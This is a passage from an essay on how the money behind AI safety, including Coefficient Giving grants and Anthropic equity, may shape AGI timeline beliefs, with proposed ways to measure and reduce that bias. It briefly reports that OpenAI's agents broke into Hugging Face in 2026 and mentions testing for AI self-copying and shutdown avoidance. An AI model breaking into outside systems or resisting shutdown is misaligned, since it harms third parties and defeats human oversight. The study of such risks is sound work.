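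Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any single source. Suppose a group refuses to take more than half its money from Good Ventures. Each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another from Good Ventures, so losing an outside dollar can reduce its income by two. If s is the largest share the group will take from its main donor, each outside dollar lets it accept up to s/(1 − s) dollars from that donor. With a limit of one-third, that is 50 cents. The limit protects the group if its main donor loses interest, but gives smaller donors more influence than the size of their gifts suggests.

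How much a group would lose by announcing that AGI is far off depends on its work. A team preparing for a crisis in 2028 would lose the main argument for its existence, while one that tests whether models deceive their users could carry on. Oehlsen thinks most of what Coefficient funds would be worth doing even if AGI is far off. Still, even a small risk of losing funding could matter to a director. If the announcement cut the chance of renewing a two-year, $6 million grant from 90% to 80%, it would cost the group $600,000 on average.

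A group could find it hard to admit that its research agenda was mistaken, because the donor may have chosen the group for that agenda and its staff may have few other skills. A general support grant makes this easier, because the group can change its plans without asking permission and only has to defend the change when the grant runs out. With a grant for a named project, it may have to ask the donor first.

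### When organisations or donors change course

There seems to be no well-documented case of a donor dropping a safety organisation for deciding that AGI was further away. Epoch AI comes closest to a test, and it kept its funding. Erdil predicted that AGI would arrive late while he worked there, and Mechanize's founders were all former Epoch staff, but Coefficient has since promised Epoch far more money than before. However, Epoch mainly produces data, which donors can use whatever their timelines, and an advocacy group with the same views might have done worse.

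Donors do withdraw money for other reasons. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, these made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking, but the decision did real harm to the grantees it affected. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists other work that Good Ventures was not funding or not fully funding:

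- political campaigns, because foundations can't contribute to them
- many think tanks outside the United States, which did not want to seem under the influence of an American organisation
- most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason, which fell below its standard for grants.

Only the last of these involves a judgement about research. Someone who still believed in agent foundations had to find another donor or move to a subject that Good Ventures preferred. If enough people moved, the field would seem to have lost faith in agent foundations, even if most of those who moved had not.

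The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, often to individuals and new projects. It made only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its managers attributed this partly to friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work. Its successor had published no grants by November, so a newcomer whose ideas didn't appeal to the large funders had one fewer place to apply.

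Researchers can also lose funding over their public statements. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to a researcher three days after announcing it, saying that his public statements were contrary to its values. The fund did not mention timelines, but the case could still make other grantees more careful about what they say on any controversial subject.

No group is known to have lost funding over its timelines, but this is not very reassuring. Donors seldom publish their reasons for rejecting an application, and a director who expected to lose money over the group's timelines might never announce them.

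### Filters that nobody designed

A donor can end up funding mostly like-minded people without asking about their views. Only about 8% of the money expected in 2026 will come from funders that *AI safety funder bulletin* lists as accepting general applications. Coefficient has open calls on particular subjects, but most large funders find grantees through their own research. Macroscopic doesn't reply to most of the proposals it receives. People who know grantmakers, or have friends who do, are more likely to be noticed.

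Short timelines have strengthened this tendency at Coefficient. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's staff had not received good applications for many important projects, so they have moved towards deciding what the field lacks and recruiting people to provide it. They closed an open call to make time for this. Important work will start sooner if they are right about what the field lacks, but outsiders have one fewer way to propose work that the staff have overlooked.

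When Coefficient Giving invited proposals on AI governance, it told applicants that knowing its general perspective would probably improve their chances. Its suggested reading included a review of timelines for transformative AI and an essay on why the easiest route to it probably leads to an AI takeover. It also expected many strong applicants to disagree with most of its staff. Outsiders can learn from this advice what grantmakers want, but they also learn to describe their work in terms that Coefficient already accepts.

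Small preferences add up over a career, as they do in promotions among stock analysts. A newcomer may need a fellowship, a job, an invitation to a private conference and then a grant. If people who expect AGI soon are just 20% more likely to succeed at each stage, an evenly split group of newcomers will end up about two to one in their favour. Critics accused the summit's organisers of inviting like-minded guests, and that summit could be one such stage.

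The same networks include people at the AI companies. The 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, from the AI news site Transformer, reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, had registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei.

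Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her suspicion is understandable, since her group wants to stop the AI development that Anthropic depends on. But a grantmaker with no ties to Anthropic might also reject PauseAI US, for example because they thought protests did not work. It is impossible to tell from the rejection alone which explanation is right.

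Other people have done well despite holding different views. Alexander Berger was sceptical about the focus on AI when he joined what became Coefficient to study global health, and he now runs it. But he has come to think that its early bets on AI were prescient, so his career is evidence that Coefficient hires sceptics, not that it promotes people who remain sceptical. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, published Elmore's accusation and discussed the danger of groupthink among Coefficient's grantees. These are only a few cases, and people who were denied an interview because of their views may never have learned why.

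### The fortune in Anthropic shares

Anthropic's listing could bring AI safety far more money than all its present funders provide. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the offer price. However, the company's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not decided when they will give or to whom, and they can't sell some of their shares for up to a year.

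About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. At $95 a share, the pledges, the match and the fund would together be worth about $156 billion. When the price fell to $87.64 two trading days later, that total dropped by $12 billion, more than six times what all the AI safety funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

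Most of this money will probably go to other causes. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes charities that work on extreme poverty and animal welfare preparing for a share of it. Many employees can't give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and money they put into donor-advised funds (accounts that hold gifts until the donor picks a charity) can stay there indefinitely. But Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that Anthropic's founders and staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give about $37 billion a year. Even 5% of that would equal all the AI safety funding expected in 2026.

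Some established donors also invested early in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led its $124 million funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt (whose money supports Schmidt Sciences) and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now called Macroscopic) also took part. Any shares they kept are now worth far more.

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, a spokesperson told the New York Times. They did not name the nonprofit. If it supports AI safety, the field's budget will still depend on Anthropic's share price. Coefficient went further in October 2026, when it said that, by default, it and Good Ventures would donate any equity they acquired by investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. This removes a financial reason to go easy on those companies and means that AI safety groups do not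 benefit when the shares rise.

### Budgets that follow the industry

Suppose a donor has $1 billion, 80% of it in AI shares, and gives away 10% of the total each year. If the shares double, the donor's giving rises from $100 million to $180 million. If they instead lose 60% of their value, it falls to $52 million. A nonprofit that hired staff during the boom might have to dismiss many of them after the crash.

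TNW argues in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* that relying on donors who own shares in AI companies makes independent scrutiny of AI dependent on the success of the companies under scrutiny. Its example is Redwood Research. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Coefficient Giving's CEO, Berger, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that work like Redwood's "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Coefficient's money has come mostly from Facebook shares so far, but the next wave of donors will own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

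TNW also argues that a crash would cut the budget for checking AI just when such checks were most needed. Whether this is true depends on what caused the crash. If shares fell because AI had stopped improving, safety researchers would have less money but more time. A donor who thinks money does the most good when AGI is near might prefer a fortune that grows when AI advances quickly. The worst case is that the shares fall while AI keeps improving, perhaps because interest rates are high or a rival company has taken the lead.

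Dependence on donors who hold AI shares most harms work aimed at late AGI. If AI hits a long plateau, there will be more reason to fund doctorates and slow research, but these donors will probably be poorer. A nonprofit has little reason to lie about timelines, since it can't raise a trillion-dollar company's share price by forecasting early AGI. But its staff may find it easier to believe that AGI will come soon, because their jobs would be safer if it did.

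### Who will the new donors support?

Critics worry that Anthropic's staff will pay for research that makes their employer look responsible and neglect groups that want to stop the company. Transformer predicts that model evaluations, alignment research and practical governance work will be well funded, and that PauseAI and MIRI will receive little. Donors may not want to harm the company that made them rich, but they may also still hold the views they held when they joined. Someone who thought it wrong to build advanced AI would probably not have joined Anthropic, so its staff might favour technical research even if their shares were worthless.

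Anthropic and its staff pay for some kinds of advocacy. The company has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and by March its employees had given about $400,000 to campaigns for four politicians. But Anthropic wants some regulation, so these donations don't show that its staff would fund a campaign to ban what it does. By law, shares that employees have pledged to charity also can't go to political campaigns, even if the donors support them.

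Donations from Anthropic employees to groups that check the company's work create a more direct conflict. Anthropic's safety policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Yet Karnofsky, who led work on the policy's latest version, has said that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for potential reviewers. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and says it is usually stricter than that in practice. Astralis refuses donations from major AI companies and all their employees. When Transformer asked in early 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from employees of these companies.

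Thousands of new donors could end the field's dependence on one couple. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a forum post, argues that people in separate organisations hedge better than the same people in one office. It adds that a single dominant funder can put off talented people who don't want to follow a party line, and leaves everyone exposed if it loses its money or reputation. New donors have been slow to appear. *AI safety funder bulletin* said in July that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

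The variety of projects that get funded depends on how many donors decide independently. Suppose each donor has a 20% chance of funding an unusual project, such as research that assumes AGI is 40 years away. With five donors who decide independently, the chance that at least one funds it rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If all five follow the same adviser, the chance falls back to 20%. Donors who are busy engineers may well want an adviser, and Coefficient and Longview are both offering to advise them. Berger told Smith that nobody knows how much of their money Coefficient will handle, because Anthropic's donors are "just [a] bunch of individuals".

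More independent donors would make it easier for bad projects to get money, since each project needs to convince only one of them. But a nonprofit that could turn to five donors would risk much less by publicly changing its position.

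## How could the effect of money on timeline beliefs be measured and reduced?

Nobody knows how much money changes AGI forecasts, partly because most comparisons so far involve different people in different jobs. Better studies are possible, but AI safety is a small field, so some of them would struggle to find enough people. To compare the average forecasts of two groups, a study needs about

n ≈ 16(s/d)²

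people in each group. Here s is the standard deviation of the answers within a group, and d is the difference the researchers hope to find. A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d at the usual 5% significance level.

### Following people as they change jobs

When a frontier AI company offers people jobs, a researcher could ask them how likely they think AGI is by 2035, then ask again a year later. If the estimates rose more among those who joined than among those who refused, that would suggest the job changed their beliefs, rather than that people who already expected AGI soon were more likely to join.

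Access to unreleased models could also cause that difference, but then it should shrink once outsiders can try those models. A difference that persists after several releases is more likely to come from money, status or colleagues.

To isolate the effect of money, researchers could compare staff hired shortly before and shortly after a jump in the company's value. Anthropic's value rose more than fivefold between its 2025 and early 2026 share sales, so two engineers who started months apart may see the same models while one holds shares worth several times as much. If the earlier hires' forecasts changed no more than the later hires' did, that would be evidence against the shares being a cause.

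Suppose the change in people's answers over a year has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point effect would take 144 people who joined a frontier company and 144 who turned one down, while a 10-point effect would take 36 of each. Even 36 who turned one down may be hard to find. MATS applicants would be easier to study, since there are far more of them and some will go on to companies, universities and nonprofits. An outside researcher should ask the questions, because applicants may tell MATS what they think its staff want to hear.

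Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic can't replace such a study. He left after four months, before any of his shares had vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But we have no forecast from before he joined, so we can't tell whether the job changed his mind.

### Applicants who only just missed a grant

Some funders score applications and fund those above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below it should be very similar, so if the narrow winners later expect AGI sooner than the narrow losers, the award is the likely cause and selection can't easily explain the difference. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. If the two groups still agree a year or two later, winning a grant probably has little effect on beliefs.

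The funder might still prefer applicants who already share its timelines. A researcher could test this by giving assessors copies of one proposal that differ only in when the applicant expects AGI.

Forecasts vary more between people than one person's forecast changes in a year. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a study needs 100 people on each side of the funding cut-off to detect a 10-point difference. In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund received about 50 applications in each of its three rounds, as one of its managers recalls in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. If one applicant in five was close to the cut-off, finding 200 such people at that rate would have taken nearly seven years. If half of the rejected applicants found money elsewhere, the expected difference would halve and the study would need 400 people on each side.

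A study could get enough people from two MATS cohorts by comparing the 50 lowest-ranked fellows in each with the 50 highest-ranked rejected applicants. But this would measure the effect of the whole fellowship, including its mentors and friendships, not only its money. Most of the field's money also isn't awarded through scored competitions, because the large funders mostly look for grantees themselves.

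### Anonymous and public answers

To detect deliberate misreporting, researchers could ask a random half of a group to publish forecasts under their names and the other half to answer anonymously. If named nonprofit staff gave earlier dates than anonymous staff, some of them would probably be trying to please donors, while professors who gave later dates than their anonymous colleagues might be protecting their reputations. No difference would count against misreporting but not against motivated reasoning, since the negotiating agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment apparently believed their own biased valuations.

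This design also needs about 100 people in each half, for each kind of employer, to detect a 10-point difference. Existing surveys are a poor substitute. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 chose whether to make their answers public, so those who agreed may differ in other ways from those who refused.

In such a small field, people may not trust a promise of anonymity. Researchers can instead ask each person to flip a coin privately, say "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise answer truthfully whether they expect AGI later than they say in public. If 65% say "yes", about 30% expect it later, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin, but the method needs about four times as many people to be as precise as asking directly.

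### Scoring short-range predictions

Predictions of when AGI will arrive can't be scored yet, but predictions about next year's models can. If company staff give a set of milestones an average probability of 60% and only 40% of them happen, the staff were 20 points too optimistic. If that happened year after year at companies but not at universities, something would be skewing the company staff's forecasts. The cause could still be selection, so researchers would need to combine the scores with job histories. If company staff were as accurate as everyone else, that would be evidence against a harmful bias, at least in short-term forecasts.

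A study of this kind needs many years more than it needs many people. If AI progress is unexpectedly fast, most of the milestones will come early together. When N questions have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only about

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 50 questions are worth 3.2 independent ones, and even a million would be worth only 3.3. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the exercise for perhaps a decade.

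The Forecasting Research Institute already collects short-range forecasts from experts and superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that in the institute's 2022 tournament the two groups often agreed about short-term AI developments but disagreed about the risk of extinction. Short-range scores may therefore be weak evidence of who is right in the long run. The institute's 2026 panel also seems to have underestimated the length of the tasks AI could complete by the end of the year, whereas a bias towards early AGI would produce an overestimate.

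### Two essay contests

Funders have also tried paying people to change the funders' minds. In September 2022 the Future Fund announced prizes for arguments that would move its estimates about AGI. It counted AGI as developed once AI could do any human's job for $25 an hour or less, or had an equally profound effect.

| Claim | Starting estimate | Wins $500,000 for moving it to | Wins $1.5 million for moving it |
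|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | Not offered |
| Existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |

These targets were demanding. By Bayes' rule, moving the first estimate from 20% to 3% requires evidence that is about eight times as likely if AGI won't arrive by 2043 as if it will. Moving it to 75% requires evidence that is 12 times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't.

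The fund also promised smaller prizes, including at least $50,000 each for the three most useful entries. Entrants might reasonably have doubted that a donor who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake, so a panel of superforecasters was to review some entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the largest prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000.

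The fund collapsed with FTX before the deadline, and Nick Beckstead, who had supplied the starting estimates, wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller version in 2023, with $225,000 for six essays on the chance of AGI by 2043 or the risk of catastrophe from it. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 entries. Chow and colleagues won one of the two $50,000 first prizes for their essay on interest rates. Quintin Pope won the other for arguing that human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outpace efforts to align it. The other four winners, who received $37,500 or $25,000 each, also wrote about risk, so only the essay on interest rates was about timelines.

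When a reader asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Jason Schukraft replied that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton", but he gave no figures. So neither contest led to a published change in a funder's estimate.

This could mean that the judges were stubborn, that the essays were weak or that the original estimates were reasonable. Readers disagreed about the quality of the winning essays. Several thought Mowshowitz had already refuted the one on interest rates, and he regretted not entering his rebuttal. Schukraft explained that the judges had looked for the best challenges to their own views, so the winners were more sceptical about AI risk than the judges were. But a funder can also be too sceptical. Marius Hobbhahn's entry, which didn't win, argued that Cotra's model should point to earlier dates, and later data on algorithmic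 progress have supported that conclusion.

### Eight weeks of argument

An opponent can answer follow-up questions, unlike an essay. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree, for which it recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and others in effective altruism, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

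The participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. At the start and again at the end, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
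|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group's median fell. The debate didn't cause all of that fall, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

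One of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR or a similar group would discover dangerous abilities, such as AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, before 2030. They calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

People who have tried adversarial collaboration on other subjects also report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated.

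Rosenberg and colleagues' project did not measure the effect of money, since it didn't compare people with different financial stakes. Open Philanthropy funded the project, but the sceptics hardly moved towards the more worried view, so the funding evidently didn't make them agree. However, eight weeks of work is a much weaker tie to a funder than a salary. Both groups also thought they would learn a lot from finding out whether their peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a trusted person's change of mind suggests new evidence, but a wish to fit in could also explain it.

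### Disclosing shares and grants

Forecasters could declare their shares and grants so that readers can take them into account. However, *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing conflicts of interest can make advice worse.

Their experiment, which Cain's dissertation of the same name describes in detail, had 147 students estimate the value of coins in jars. Some were advisers, who could examine each jar closely. The others saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, received an adviser's suggestion and earned more for an accurate estimate. The jars held $18.16 on average.

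| What earned the adviser more | Average advice | Amount above the adviser's private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Advisers may have expected listeners to discount what they said, or felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. The listeners didn't discount enough, so they earned less with disclosure than without it, and the advisers earned more. Cain and his colleagues got similar results with advice about house prices, and a later replication also found that disclosure makes advisers more biased.

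Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which advisers earned a prize if people chose the worse of two lotteries. Of the people who received this bad advice, 52% followed it when they didn't know about the prize and 81% when the adviser told them. They trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable rejecting it. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reports that in a later version, 84% complied when the adviser made the disclosure and 52% when someone else did. A student whose mentor recommends joining the mentor's own company might feel a lot of this pressure, while a stranger reading an AGI forecast online feels little.

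In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Without disclosure, 63% accepted one, but only 33% did when they knew they would have to reveal it, and the average advice became much less biased. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure typically made professional financial and medical advisers less biased, probably because it reminded them to put clients first.

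Disclosure should work best for people who can avoid a conflict of interest. A model evaluator can refuse money from AI companies, as METR does, and a grantmaker can sell their AI shares. An engineer paid largely in shares has less choice, and declaring them may just make the engineer feel free to argue harder. Readers also need something to compare the forecast with. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave biased advice less weight when they also received unbiased advice, but only if the two arrived together, both advisers' interests were disclosed and the biased advice was obviously biased. A news report could similarly print a company employee's forecast beside one from someone with no shares.

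### Recusal, longer grants and paid sceptics

Grantmakers already have rules about personal conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grant investigators to disclose relevant relationships and financial interests, and update their disclosures at least once a year. The legal team can then have them tell the people approving a grant about a conflict, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw from the decision. Staff can't trade shares in companies on a restricted list, and the investment rules also cover bets on prediction markets.

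Outsiders see little of this. Open Philanthropy used to disclose relationships in its grant descriptions, but it generally stopped in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures to protect the privacy of staff and grantees, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. The people approving grants still see such disclosures. Publishing a yearly count of conflicts and withdrawals would let donors see how often the rules matter without exposing anyone's private life.

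Recusal can stop a grantmaker from paying a close friend, but it can't stop them from preferring people who share their timelines, because a fund couldn't operate if everyone with an opinion about AGI had to recuse themselves. Recusal also removes the person who knows the applicant best, which is a significant loss when grantmakers are scarce. A sensible compromise is to let recused grantmakers answer colleagues' questions without taking part in the decision. For large grants, adding a reviewer with very different timelines could reduce the bias towards shared timelines more than another recusal rule would.

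Longer grants protect people who change their minds. A group that reaches an unwelcome conclusion at a random point in its grant will have, on average, six months of funding left if the grant lasts one year and 18 months if it lasts three. But a donor who expects AGI soon may not want to commit money for so long, and the pressure returns as renewal approaches. A funder could measure the benefit by randomly offering borderline applicants either one-year or three-year grants, then comparing the two groups' anonymous forecasts.

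Open Philanthropy has given one potential critic this kind of security. Schukraft notes that in December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute. The following year it gave the institute another $75,000 for its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters were far less worried about extinction than experts were. Open Philanthropy called the results the best recent challenge to its own views on AI.

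Paying people to be sceptical also creates a bias, because a sceptic who becomes convinced that AGI is near may lose their income. The Future Fund acknowledged a similar problem with its prizes, which rewarded people for disagreeing with it, so it also offered $200,000 for the best statement of a view it might already hold. A donor can avoid most of the problem by hiring people who disagree, fixing their pay in advance and promising to publish whatever they conclude.
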